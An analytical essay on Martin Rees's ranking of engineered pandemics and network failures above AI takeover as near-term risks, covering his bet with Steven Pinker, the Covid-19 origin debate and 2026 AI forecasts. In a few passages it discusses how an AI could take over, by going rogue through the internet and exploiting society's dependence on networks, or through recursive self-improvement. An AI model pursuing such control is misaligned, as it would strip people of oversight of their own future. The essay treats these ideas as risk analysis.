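# Martin Rees on why engineered pandemics are a nearer danger than AI takeover

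## What Rees claims, and where he has claimed it

Martin Rees (born 1942) is a British cosmologist who was one of the first to propose that enormous black holes power quasars, the very bright centres of some distant galaxies. He was President of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, from 2005 to 2010, and held the honorary title of Astronomer Royal from 1995 to 2025. For more than twenty years he has also written and lectured about how new technology could go badly wrong. In 2012 he founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. The centre develops methods for evaluating new global risks. *Meet the Co-Founder of an Apocalypse Think Tank*, a June 2015 interview with Rees in Scientific American, gives the example of working out whether a robot takeover is science fiction or a real possibility.

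Rees thinks that over the next decade or two, a pathogen that people have engineered or let escape is a larger danger than an AI takeover, and so is the misuse or failure of the computer networks on which everyone now depends. He still takes AI seriously. He expects machines to surpass humans in the long run, and in 2023 he signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Whether these views are consistent depends on which events he is comparing and over what period.

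### The terms

Rees divides biological disasters into *bio-error* and *bio-terror*. Bio-error is an accident, such as a pathogen escaping from a laboratory. Bio-terror is the deliberate release of a dangerous pathogen by a group or an individual. An *engineered pandemic* is one caused by a pathogen that people have modified or built, whether it was released accidentally or deliberately. Some cases of bio-error and bio-terror are not engineered pandemics. For example, a natural virus that leaks from a laboratory freezer is bio-error, but nobody engineered it, and a terrorist could release an engineered pathogen that dies out after infecting a few hundred people.

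*Narrow AI* is built for particular tasks, such as balancing an electricity grid or recognising faces, unlike AI that matches people across nearly all tasks. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks. In an *AI takeover*, AI systems would gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. A person can expect superintelligent machines and still doubt that they will take over.

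Rees counts narrow AI among the near dangers. In an email interview with the science writer Mark Wolverton for Undark's *On Humanity's Tenuous Future*, shortly after his 2018 book came out, Rees named "bio, cyber, IT, and AI" as technologies whose misuse, by error or by design, could let a small group trigger a catastrophe. The claim that "bio is worse than AI" is therefore ambiguous unless someone specifies which AI danger they mean.

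Catastrophes also differ in severity. A *global catastrophe* kills millions or breaks down societies across the world, but humanity may recover from it. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. The distinction doesn't depend on the death toll alone. A plague that killed half the people on Earth would be the worst event in history, but it wouldn't be existential if the survivors rebuilt. An AI takeover could be existential without killing anyone if it permanently ended human control.

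Rees helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, but he mostly talks about global catastrophes rather than extinction. In a 2020 interview, Futures Podcast's *Ensuring Humanity's Survival w/ Lord Martin Rees*, he said he preferred the phrase "extreme threats" because it doesn't require anyone to imagine the whole species being wiped out. He asks people to imagine instead an end to the steady progress they have got used to.

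### The ranking since 2003

The book that made Rees known for this subject came out in 2003, as *Our Final Hour* in the United States and *Our Final Century* in Britain. In the prologue, which the bookseller eCampus reproduces, he writes that some of the new threats are "already upon us" while others are "still conjectural". Engineered airborne viruses, he goes on, could wipe out populations; rogue nanomachines or superintelligent computers "may even one day" threaten us. He never says outright which threats are the conjectural ones, but "even one day" makes it fairly plain where the computers go. (They aren't a footnote either. At the head of the first chapter stands the remark that a superintelligent machine could be the last invention humans ever make.)

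Rees gives one near date in the prologue, predicting that perhaps within a decade some individuals would have the power to cause events on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks of the time. He thought one fanatic with the mindset of the people who write computer viruses could do this without an organised network. He already paired biology with computing in his examples of accidents, which are a fast-spreading pathogen and a "devastating software error".

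In a review for the *Independent*, *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, Turney (2003) wrote that bio-error and bio-terror alarmed Rees most, and judged engineered viruses "closer to reality" than the other horrors in the book. Rees had by then bet $1,000 that a biological disaster with a million victims would occur by 2020, and the psychologist Steven Pinker later accepted the bet.

About ten years after the book, though, Rees declined to rank the technologies. When a reporter asked which one concerned him most, in an interview that appears on Gizmodo, he said it was premature to pick one threat over another: "we just don't know." The ranking he gives more confidently elsewhere is a well-read outsider's judgement, not the result of a calculation.

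By June 2015 Rees was again willing to rank the risks. He told Scientific American that bio-error and bio-terror "rank highest on my personal risk register" over the medium term, by which he meant 10 to 20 years. This is probably the best single statement of his position, because he names the dangers, gives a period, and places them above every other risk on his list. That list must include AI, since he had described the disagreements among AI experts just earlier in the interview.

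Rees next gave a slightly shorter period. In an essay from about 2016 for the *WorldPost*, he called concerns about bio-error and bio-terror "relatively near-term", meaning within 10 or 15 years. In another essay, which Gulf Times carried, he wrote that both are "possible" within the next 10 to 15 years. "Possible" is much weaker than "likely", and neither essay gives a probability.

Rees's second general book on these questions, *On the Future*, appeared in October 2018, and he repeated the ten-or-fifteen-year horizon in later talks. His February address to the House of Lords, also called *On the Future* (Rees, 2019), drew on the book and gave the horizon directly after a passage on what small groups could do with biological and cyber technology. *Some Thoughts on 2050 and Beyond* (Rees, 2019), which he read to the American Philosophical Society that April, has the same wording in the same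 place. So by 2019 the period covered cyber threats as well as biological ones. He had already paired the two before the book came out, in a conversation for Carnegie Council's *On the Future* (2018), where he described his worry as "particularly about bio and cyber".

In the House of Lords, Rees went straight from near-term concerns to the question "What about 2050 and beyond?", and discussed robotics and AI under that heading. But much of what he described was already happening or close to it: faults that engineers can't trace in software that makes decisions about people, face recognition, fake videos, and the loss of professional work. The order of his topics is therefore some evidence of when he thinks superintelligence could arrive, but poor evidence of when he thinks AI in general becomes a concern.

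In an August 2019 interview for the *Observer*, Tucker (2019) asked Rees whether climate change was the threat that concerned him most. Rees replied that "the most worrying thing" on a 10- or 20-year timescale was the misuse of cyber- and biotechnology, and added that he feared states as well as individuals, and "error as well as terror". He may not have meant to rank this misuse above AI, though that is the literal meaning of his reply. The question didn't mention AI, and the misuse of cybertechnology could well include the misuse of narrow AI.

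Rees's explicit comparison of biological threats and AI comes from an October 2018 podcast, Future of Life Institute's *Martin Rees on the Prospects for Humanity* (2018). The institute is a non-profit that works on existential risks. When its interviewer, Ariel Conn, remarked that she had been hearing less about biotechnology since she had become more focused on AI, Rees answered that "we should worry far more about bio threats than about AI in my opinion". He gave no time frame, and he didn't say whether he meant AI takeover, the misuse of narrow AI, or both.

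A more recent interview on Keen On America, Andrew Keen's podcast, partly fills this gap by comparing biological threats with AI takeover by name. According to the summary published with the interview, Rees is "very skeptical" of takeover and ranks biological threats and the collapse of networks first among near-term dangers.

Elsewhere, readers have inferred the ranking from emphasis. CSER's *Vox interviews Martin Rees* reproduces a passage in which the Vox interviewer describes Rees's biggest fear as the power that technology gives to a few people. The interviewer's examples are malicious code, a deadly virus and a physics experiment gone wrong. He mentions AI only afterwards, as a danger whose seriousness depends on whom one asks. This is a fair impression of Rees as the book's author, but it can't establish what he thinks about takeover in particular.

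### What the fifty-fifty was about

Rees's most often quoted estimate comes from the 2003 prologue, where he put the odds at "no better than fifty-fifty" that "our present civilisation on Earth" would last until 2100. Many people have since misreported this as a 50% chance of human extinction. Salon made this error in a 2018 headline, *British astrophysicist warns humanity has 50 percent chance of surviving the 21st*. In the same month, Conn described the estimate to Rees as a 50/50 chance of "some sort of existential risk", and he answered the rest of her question without correcting her.

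Rees gave 50/50 odds for the survival of civilisation, but his publishers presented them as odds for humanity. The blurb for the British edition, reproduced on the bookseller QBD's page *Will the Human Race Survive the Twenty-First Century?*, has Rees suggesting that "our species" has only a 50/50 chance. The diplomat Crispin Tickell (2003), in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, complained that the title had lost its original question mark and gained the subtitle *The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*. He then quoted Rees's sentence correctly and disagreed with it, because he had more faith in human ingenuity. Wakefield (2004), in *Doom and Gloom by 2100*, a profile for *Scientific American*, also applied the odds to civilisation.

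The surrounding text makes Rees's famous sentence easier to misread. Just before it, he suggests that the most crucial place and time since the big bang could be here and now. Just after it, he warns that this century's technology could foreclose the "human and posthuman future". That warning is about existential catastrophe, and a hurried reader could easily assume the famous sentence is too.

In *Our Fragile Future*, a Vision interview about his 2003 book, Rees said he was not predicting the end of the world. He saw a 50 percent chance that civilisation would suffer "a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war", but he thought it unlikely that everyone would be wiped out. Fifteen years later he told Undark that it was "most unlikely that our species would be wiped out", though we would be lucky to avoid major setbacks to civilisation. His view on extinction seems hardly to have changed.

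The event that Rees gives fifty-fifty odds has changed. In the book, present civilisation fails to survive. In the *Vision* interview, it suffers a setback on the scale of a nuclear war, which some form of it might well survive. By the Gizmodo interview, when Rees called the odds "about the same", he was talking about something that would "significantly set back civilization", and he didn't specify the scale. Many terrible events would fall short of a nuclear war. In a lecture that the New Statesman (2014) printed, Rees said the disaster that Europe had risked during the Cold War would have killed hundreds of millions and shattered all its cities.

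Rees's fifty-fifty estimate can't support his ranking of pathogens over AI. The estimate runs to 2100, while the ranking covers only ten or twenty years. It also combines all causes, including nuclear war, environmental collapse and superintelligent computers. Turney called the figure "pretty much guesswork", which seems about right.

### The claim in testable form

Taken together, Rees's predictions that give a timeframe amount roughly to the claim that, within ten to twenty years of when he made them, a global catastrophe from bio-error, bio-terror, or the misuse or failure of narrow AI and computer networks is more likely than an AI takeover.

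That version is the easiest to defend because it combines several dangers on one side of the comparison. The more interesting version ranks biology alone above takeover, and Rees's remark to Conn and the 2015 risk register suggest that he believes this too. A third version would rank biology above everything AI might do, including its misuse by criminals and states. Rees's words to Conn could mean this, but the list he gave Undark in the same year includes AI misuse alongside biology, so it would be unfair to hold him to this version.

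Rees's statements are vaguest about severity. His wager required only a million victims, while he explained the setback in his fifty-fifty estimate as something like a nuclear war. For the near-term claim, a reasonable threshold for a global catastrophe is millions dead or societies breaking down across the world. That is well below the severity of a nuclear war, and it allows for Rees's belief that modern societies would break down at a death toll that medieval villages could absorb.

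Rees has restated the claim several times, and each time the twenty-year period starts again. It ends in 2035 if counted from the *Scientific American* interview and in 2039 if counted from the *Observer* interview. If neither catastrophe happened by then, that would not refute him, because he is comparing two probabilities that could both be small. An AI takeover before 2039 with no biological catastrophe before it would count heavily against him, and a laboratory pathogen that killed millions would count in his favour. Without either event, the claim has to be judged on indirect evidence about how hard it is to make and release a dangerous pathogen and how close AI systems are to being able to take control. A pathogen that somebody builds with an AI system's help and then releases on purpose counts as bio-terror, because a person decided to release it.

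## Why Rees puts engineered pandemics first

Rees first compares the equipment needed for nuclear weapons and for biotechnology. Building an atomic bomb takes large plants that serve no other purpose, so inspectors know what to look for. But biotechnology equipment is small and *dual-use*, meaning that people can use it for good or harm. Rees (2017), in *Curtains For Us All?*, a talk for the website Edge, pointed out that many university and industrial laboratories already have the techniques that worry him. Amateurs have taken them up too, and he called biohacking "a student sport almost".

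He then argues that no rule will hold everywhere. His usual example is a pair of influenza experiments from 2011–12, in which research groups in the Netherlands and Wisconsin found it surprisingly easy to make a flu virus both more virulent and more transmissible. This was *gain-of-function research*, which gives a pathogen new abilities in order to study it. Its defenders said it would help vaccine makers stay ahead of natural mutations. Critics feared that the altered virus would escape, or that terrorists would release it. Rees (2021), in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, an article that he and Pinker wrote together for the *New Statesman*, recounted what followed: the US government stopped funding such experiments in 2014 and relaxed the ban in 2017. (A funding ban, in any case, binds only people who want the money.)

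Rees doubts that anyone could repeat the success of the 1975 Asilomar conference, which optimists often cite, because researchers now work all over the world and under much more commercial pressure. At Asilomar, leading molecular biologists agreed on kinds of genetic experiment that nobody should do. Rees thinks that researchers followed the guidelines, which were, if anything, overcautious. He says that governments could agree on guidelines today but could no more enforce them globally than they can enforce drug or tax laws, so he expects that somebody, somewhere, will do whatever can be done.

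The comparison with drug laws seems too pessimistic about accidents. Drug laws fail because millions of people want drugs, whereas hardly anyone wants a pandemic, and a safety rule that most laboratories followed would remove much of the risk of a leak. Biotechnology also has some checkpoints. In his blog post *Exaggerating the risks*, the philosopher Thorstad (2023) criticises Toby Ord's much higher estimates of biological risk but accepts his figure that synthetic biology companies screen about 80% of orders for dangerous material. But a determined person needs only one gap, and there is a large one if about 20% of orders go unscreened.

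Rees fears that someone who thinks there are too many humans, and doesn't care which of them die, might use an engineered pathogen. He accepts that governments have mostly held back from biological weapons because nobody can control where a pathogen spreads, and that a terrorist group with a definite aim has the same reason to hold back. But that reason wouldn't deter someone who doesn't care who dies. In the Edge talk he imagined an "ecology fanatic" with the mindset of the most extreme animal-rights activists, and put this figure at the top of his list of fairly realistic scares. He granted that such a person is unlikely, "but the point is that one such person is too many".

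An engineered pandemic could also start by accident. Rees and Pinker wrote in 2021 that many hundreds of laboratories study and modify dangerous pathogens, and noted that a leak from the Pirbright laboratory in Surrey caused a serious outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in 2007. Rees writes more about lone fanatics than about accidents, but accidents may be the stronger half of his case, and his bet with Pinker came to depend entirely on the possibility of one.

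### The wager

In 2002, when the magazine *Wired* started a series of "long bets" on the future, Rees bet $1,000 that bio-error or bio-terror would "have killed a million people" by 2020. That wording is from his 2003 book, in a passage that Hennessy's View reproduces in *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet*.

The terms on the Long Bets website are easier for Rees to meet than the prediction in his book. They require only a million *casualties* from one event within six months, a period that could begin as late as the last day of 2020. *Better Long* (Ostertag, 2020) quotes the rule that casualties should ideally include "victims requiring hospitalization" and exclude deaths that the pathogen caused only indirectly. An outbreak that put a million people in hospital and killed 50,000 would therefore win the bet without fulfilling the prediction in the book. Rees has used both versions.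 In *On the Future* he recalled giving a 50% chance to the harder one, a million *deaths*.

Pinker took the other side of the bet in 2017, for $400 that would go to charity. (*On the Future* gives the figure as $200, perhaps because each man put up half.) He argued on the website that people take pessimists for serious thinkers and optimists for naive ones, which distorts estimates of the odds, and that earlier prophecies of doom had failed. He also argued from base rates that an extreme and specific kind of event is unlikely if it has never happened. By his count there had been two successful bioterror attacks. A cult had made 751 people ill without killing anyone, and the anthrax letters had killed five. An accidental leak of Soviet anthrax had killed 66, and none of the three events came close to a million victims.

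Covid-19 was easily large enough to meet the bet's threshold. Matt Ridley, a science writer who thinks the virus probably came from a laboratory, counted at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December, so the second half of the year alone would have satisfied even the version of the bet that counts deaths. But Rees had worded the bet to exclude natural pandemics, so the result depended on where the virus came from.

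When the bet came due in the first week of January 2021, most experts thought that the virus had jumped from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner. The two men agreed at once by email to wait, because neither thought he could rule out a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. By June, when they published their article, the laboratory theory had gained support and President Biden had ordered an intelligence report. They warned that the bet might never be settled.

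According to Ridley, Rees and Pinker agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of 11 had stated that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. The test came from a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), which resolved "No", so Pinker won by the agreed test.

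The result is almost no evidence of where the virus came from. Ridley went through the list shortly before the deadline and found that most of the agencies had taken no position, which under the rules counted in Pinker's favour. Rees told Ridley that the odds had tilted towards a laboratory origin, and even Pinker put the probability of a leak at 0.6. Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*, a letter to the *Spectator*, conceded that his victory "does not resolve the scientific question".

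Official assessments haven't resolved it since. In January 2025 the CIA favoured a laboratory origin, but with low confidence, and still considered both a research-related and a natural origin plausible. Fortune (2025) reported that the agency had reanalysed existing intelligence and had no new evidence. The World Health Organization's advisory group on the question also left both possibilities open in its June 2025 report.

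### What seventeen quiet years are worth

Suppose that Covid-19 was natural, so that Rees's event never happened. How badly does that count against him?

If the risk is the same every year, a 50% chance over about 17 years works out to roughly 4% a year, since (1 − 0.04)^17 ≈ 0.5. Seventeen years without the event had a probability of one half on Rees's estimate, and of practically one if the risk is near zero. Those years therefore only double the odds of the near-zero view relative to Rees's. Someone who began undecided between the two should now favour the near-zero view by two to one, while someone who began at nine to one in Rees's favour should still favour him by four and a half to one.

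Rees would say that the risk has grown as the techniques have spread, so most of his 50% fell in the later years. This doesn't change the result, because the probability of getting through the whole period is still one half.

Smaller risks are harder still to rule out:

| Risk per year | Chance of no event in 17 years | Chance of at least one event in the next 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 50% | 56% |
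| 1% | 84% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2% |

A risk of 1% a year would be alarming, and it is hard to distinguish from a risk of 0.1% using the record. Rees's ranking holds as long as biological catastrophe is more likely than an AI takeover over the same years, even if the 4% figure is wrong.

The economist Robin Hanson, reviewing Rees's book in "On the Future by Rees" on his blog Overcoming Bias, called the 50% estimate "crazy huge" and said that he and many others would gladly have bet against it. He may well be right, but the years without a catastrophe are weak evidence for his view. His better evidence is that individuals and small groups don't seem to cause more harm than they used to, although Rees's argument about technology implies that they should. Rees's defence of the number is thin. He has said that many colleagues, some better informed than he was, thought a catastrophe even more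 likely, which shows only that he wasn't an outlier among the people he talked to.

In an essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker argued more generally that a probability for a rare catastrophe mostly reflects the forecaster's confidence, because nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the outcomes. Vivid scenarios inflate the estimate, and fitting a curve to past disasters doesn't help much because the data on the largest ones are too scattered. This is a good objection to Rees's 50%, but it applies equally to anyone who confidently puts the risk near zero. Pinker's 0.6 for a laboratory leak is also hard to reconcile with his base rates. If a leak probably did kill millions of people, the view that such an event was next to impossible can't have a probability of much more than 0.4.

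Pinker also thinks that false alarms do damage. His examples are the imaginary "missile gap" that fed the nuclear arms race and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Rees doesn't really dispute this. In their joint article, they worried that proof of a laboratory leak could turn people against science and lead to clumsy regulation that would slow down medicine. Rees disagrees with Pinker about long-run trends. He accepts that violence, poverty and disease have declined, but compares the record to financial markets, where one sudden loss can wipe out years of gradual gains.

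### How many people could do it?

Pinker's strongest argument against the threat of a lone fanatic is that a successful attack requires several unlikely things at once. Few people want senseless mass killing, only a fraction of them have the knowledge, skill, intelligence and discipline to engineer a pathogen, and complicated plots tend to fail through mishaps, incompetence, betrayal or surveillance. Rees replies that one success is enough if the damage spreads round the world. He is right about the harm, but the scale of the harm doesn't make a success any more likely.

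In his statement for the bet, Rees predicted that by 2020 "thousands – even millions" of people would be able to cause a catastrophic biological disaster. If deliberate attacks had to account for the whole 4% a year, each capable person would need about one chance in 25 million of carrying out a successful attack in a given year if there were a million such people, or one in 25,000 if there were a thousand. The lower rate could reflect a few murderous people in a large population, but the higher rate would require capable biologists to be an unusually dangerous group. Rees's estimate covers both cases, and he gives no evidence for choosing between them.

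Thorstad collects reasons to think that few people are capable of engineering a pandemic. He quotes Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, who studied the risks of synthetic biology and concluded that a bioterrorist would most likely use a less than ideal strain and a crude method of release, and would kill far fewer people than in popular scenarios. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had several thousand members, some with advanced training in biology, but it failed to make an anthrax weapon and killed its victims with chemicals. Thorstad adds that the cult never aimed to destroy humanity, contrary to what Ord and others have supposed. If so, the cult isn't an example of Rees's fanatic, although it is among the best-known cases cited.

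The Soviet biological weapons programme provides evidence both for and against Rees's view. At its height it employed 9,000 scientists in more than a dozen secret laboratories, yet a specialist whom Thorstad quotes judged that they never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. This weakens the case that one person acting alone could engineer a pandemic. But a programme that size stayed secret, which supports Rees's point that biological work is much easier to hide than nuclear work. The Soviet failure is also an imperfect guide to the threat Rees describes, because a battlefield weapon has to be controllable and his fanatic doesn't want control.

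Thorstad claims that most experts are sceptical, but one reader who followed up his references for this found two papers with seven authors between them, and a panel of four. Still, sceptics aren't alone in doubting the danger from loners. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI on how AI might make such attacks easier, starts from the premise that technical barriers currently make the lone-wolf attacks it examines "very unlikely". Rees's nightmare of a lone attacker seems a poor guide to where the risk lay when he first described it. Accidents in well-equipped laboratories are a more plausible source, because the people there already have the skills, and Pinker's multiplication doesn't apply to people who mean no harm.

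Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that a pathogen could cause extinction or a permanent collapse. He and Rees hardly disagree on this, since Rees also thinks that humanity would very probably survive. A study that Thorstad finds reassuring even supports Rees's case. The US government commissioned the thousand-page study of gain-of-function research in 2014, and Thorstad is reassured because it doesn't mention existential risk. But its modellers considered casualty figures as high as 80 million, which is far short of extinction but 80 times the threshold in Rees's bet.

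### Hospitals and social order

Rees ends his argument by comparing modern societies with medieval ones. English villages kept functioning in the 14th century even when the Black Death halved their populations, and Rees attributes this to fatalism. People in rich countries now feel entitled to treatment. He expects social order to break down once the hospitals are full, because people will know that a treatment exists and that they aren't getting it.

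Rees has given different thresholds for when a pandemic would cause social disorder. In 2017 he saw "a real risk of social breakdown" even if only one person in 1,000 caught the disease. Speaking to the American Philosophical Society in 2019, he expected "serious unrest" before the fatality rate reached 1%. He was more definite in the essay that Gulf Times carried, writing that social order "would collapse" once there were more patients than hospitals could treat.

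Hanson disagreed before Covid-19 tested the claim, writing that social order mostly holds in big temporary crises and would "stay fine with one percent infected".

On this point Hanson was right. In almost every rich country far more than one person in 1,000 caught the virus, and in the spring of 2020 hospitals in northern Italy and New York had more patients than they could properly treat. There were protests, panic buying and a severe economic shock. But power, water and policing carried on, and most people put up with restrictions on a scale few governments had ever tried. According to research that Thorstad cites, such measures may have cut cases in Wuhan and the surrounding province 67-fold by the end of February 2020, which a collapsing society could hardly have managed. In the 2021 article Rees called the pandemic a wake-up call about preparation, and he didn't return to his prediction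 of breakdown.

Rees could argue that Covid-19 killed only a small percentage of the people it infected, and that a much deadlier disease might keep the staff of power stations and food depots at home. *On the Future* does mention key workers staying at home. But fear of dying would cause that breakdown, at a level of lethality Rees never specified. He predicted a breakdown caused by overflowing hospitals and frustrated entitlement while the infected were still a tiny minority. Covid-19 is strong evidence against that prediction, though we can infer little from it about a deadlier disease.

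Rees could drop the prediction and still rank engineered pandemics first. Covid-19 killed millions of people while essential services kept running, and a pathogen from a laboratory that killed as many would be a global catastrophe by its death toll alone.

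## Why Rees doubts an early AI takeover but expects machines to prevail later

Rees's near-term worry about computers is mostly about society's dependence on them. Power, air traffic control, banking and food deliveries all run on networks, and a breakdown in one can spread to the rest. Rees (2015) warned in *A Christmas message from Martin Rees*, an extract from an Oxford lecture, that supermarket shelves would be empty within days if deliveries stopped. In March 2020 he said on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape that a massive cyberattack on the East Coast of the United States would bring "complete anarchy within a few days". He cited a 2012 report in which the US Defense Department said such an attack would merit a nuclear response if a hostile state were behind it. In his interview with Keen On America he said society would last "two or three days".

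He is probably too pessimistic about the anarchy. Hurricane Maria knocked out Puerto Rico's whole electricity grid in September 2017, and many homes went without power for months. About 3,000 people died in the aftermath, by the estimate that the island's government adopted, but social order didn't collapse in the first few days or later. That is roughly one death for every 1,100 inhabitants. At the same rate, a similar failure across a region of 100 million people would kill about 90,000, and it would have to reach billions of people to kill millions. (This is a very rough guide. The storm did more than cut the power, and the island could get help from the mainland, which half a continent might not.)

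The dependence is real. In a single week of November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, the Associated Press (2026) reported no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them.

In his 2019 paper for the American Philosophical Society, Rees said that AI could already manage electricity grids and traffic flow better than people. He worries more about letting it make decisions about individuals. If an algorithm sends someone to prison, recommends surgery for them or lowers their credit rating, he thinks they should be able to see the reasons and contest them, even if there is compelling evidence that machines decide better on average. He also expects a "multinational quasi-monopoly"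 to hold the records of everyone's movements, health and spending, which would shift power from governments to companies.

These are serious complaints about how people should live with AI, but neither seems likely to kill millions. Rees (2015) described a more dangerous scenario in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, where a "hyper computer" could give whoever controlled it dominance over international finance and strategy. He thought this only a quantitative step beyond what some hedge funds were already doing. A person would still control the machine, so this would be misuse of AI, not an AI takeover.

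### Stupid people and clumsy machines

Rees often uses a joke when he discusses AI takeover. In the 2019 paper he attributes it to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who created the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thinks that for many decades we will be less concerned about artificial intelligence than about "real stupidity". The 2015 lecture has nearly the same joke, with "natural stupidity" and without Brooks's name. Both times Rees presents it as the view of one group of experts, alongside another group who already want guidelines for AI. The joke may suggest that he sympathizes with the first group, but he doesn't argue for their view in his own voice.

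In a 2018 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Rees expected takeover to be "rather slower than many of the evangelists suspect". He later told Andrew Keen he was "very skeptical" of it. That conversation took place between October 2024 and early 2026, since Keen introduces the previous day's guest, Geoffrey Hinton, as a Nobel laureate. Rees may have moved from thinking takeover would be slow to thinking it unlikely, but two quoted words are too little evidence to be sure. Keen's own claim that we are "preparing for the wrong apocalypse" goes further than anything he quotes from Rees on the subject.

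Rees doubts an early AI takeover partly because machines are bad at physical tasks. In 2015 he pointed out that robots were clumsy at moving pieces on a real chessboard and couldn't tie your shoelaces or cut your toenails. Four years later he still thought they were clumsy compared to children.

It isn't clear why an AI would need manual dexterity to take over. In the same 2015 lecture, Rees describes how a machine might "go rogue" by infiltrating the internet and manipulating the rest of the world from there. He also believes that society would fall apart within days if its networks failed. If he is right, whoever controls the networks has enormous power over everyone else, and an AI system could hold that power without being able to handle objects well. His fear of network failure therefore weakens one of his reasons for not fearing a takeover.

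Rees's record of predicting how fast AI will progress is mixed at best. In 2018 he expected to wait a long time for driverless cars on ordinary roads, and wasn't sure that people would ever accept them in a traditional city. Waymo, a sister company of Google, now sells rides in driverless cars on ordinary streets in San Francisco and several other American cities. Rees would not be very surprised by this error, since he wrote in *How soon will robots take over the world?* (Rees, 2015) that scientists are "rotten forecasters" and often worse than writers of science fiction.

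### Surges that level off

In late 2024, in a short video for Digital Science, a research technology company, Rees gave a more general reason for doubting that AI would race ahead. As Kundu paraphrases him in *Professor Lord Martin Rees on artificial intelligence*, new technologies improve quickly for a while and then level off. Only 12 years passed between Sputnik, the first satellite, and the first Moon landing, but human spaceflight has made little progress since. The jumbo jet came 50 years after the first transatlantic flight, and airliners have barely changed in the half-century since. Rees concluded that nobody should assume the present surge in AI will continue exponentially.

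This is a sensible warning against extrapolating a trend for ever, but it has several problems as a reason to expect AI to stop short of superintelligence.

Rees has said that spaceflight stalled because of money. He told the Future of Life Institute that the Apollo programme took about 4% of the US federal budget, whereas NASA now gets about 0.6%. Once the Americans had beaten the Russians to the Moon, they had no reason to keep spending that much. Rees thought that people would have reached Mars within 10 or 15 years if the spending had continued. Investment in AI is still rising steeply, so AI hasn't had the funding cut that he blames for stalling spaceflight.

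Airliners ran into a physical obstacle, because flying faster than sound burns more fuel than most passengers will pay for. AI may also face an obstacle, but Rees doesn't say what it would be or why it would stop AI short of human ability. One possibility is that models, which learn largely from what people have written, will stall at about the level of the writers.

Computer chips are a closer precedent for AI than aircraft are, and they improved exponentially for more than half a century. Rees often uses the result to argue in the other direction. He says smartphones would have seemed like magic 20 years earlier, so we should keep our minds open about what the next decades will bring.

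Even if we accept his two examples, they give very different dates for the end of the AI surge. If it began in 2012, when neural networks started to win image-recognition contests by wide margins, a surge as long as spaceflight's would have ended in 2024, the year Rees was speaking, while one as long as aviation's would last until 2062. The space race also levelled off only after it had reached the Moon, and it would be no comfort if AI levelled off only after passing human ability.

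### What has happened since

AI didn't level off in 2025 or 2026. METR, a group that tests AI models, estimated that when Rees made the video, the best models could manage software tasks that take a skilled person less than an hour. The best models now often finish tasks that would take a day or more. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven, and OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models stall at the level of the people they learn from, at least in mathematics.

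Some mathematicians have drawn personal conclusions. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject, in the summer of 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. According to Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, one of his two reasons was that he didn't see much future for the kind of mathematics he liked doing. (The other was the danger that AI could kill everyone.)

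The British government doesn't expect a plateau soon either. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the House of Lords that the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models, had reported a sharp rise in capabilities over 18 months and thought continued growth "almost certain".

Two years of rapid progress can't disprove a claim about what happens eventually, but they do show that Rees's warning came too early to help much with the near term, the period his ranking covers. He hadn't seen the systems of 2026 when he made the video, so it would be unfair to treat it as his judgment of them.

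Forecasts of when AI will surpass human abilities in general have become much shorter than Rees's ten to twenty years. Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks, put superintelligence 5 to 20 years away in Keen On America's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton warns that We're Creating 'Alien Beings'*. In February 2026 Lord Leong, answering for the government in the Lords, said that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Hansard, 2026). Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thought in June that full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years (Reed, 2026).

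The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All its authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow progress. They see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

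That is weak evidence for such a precise date, but it points to the biggest difference between AI and Rees's examples. A better AI system can help build its successor, which a faster aeroplane can't do. Rees described a version of this argument in the 2015 lecture, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's idea of an "intelligence explosion" in which machines that have surpassed us design still more powerful ones, but the comparison with jumbo jets doesn't answer it.

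Rees could find better support in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the idea that AI may automate AI research. But they don't assume that this ends in superintelligence, and they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where someone can check the answer and its performance on open-ended ones. Mathematical proofs and much software are easy to check, so the most spectacular results of 2026 may make AI seem closer than it is to matching people at everything else.

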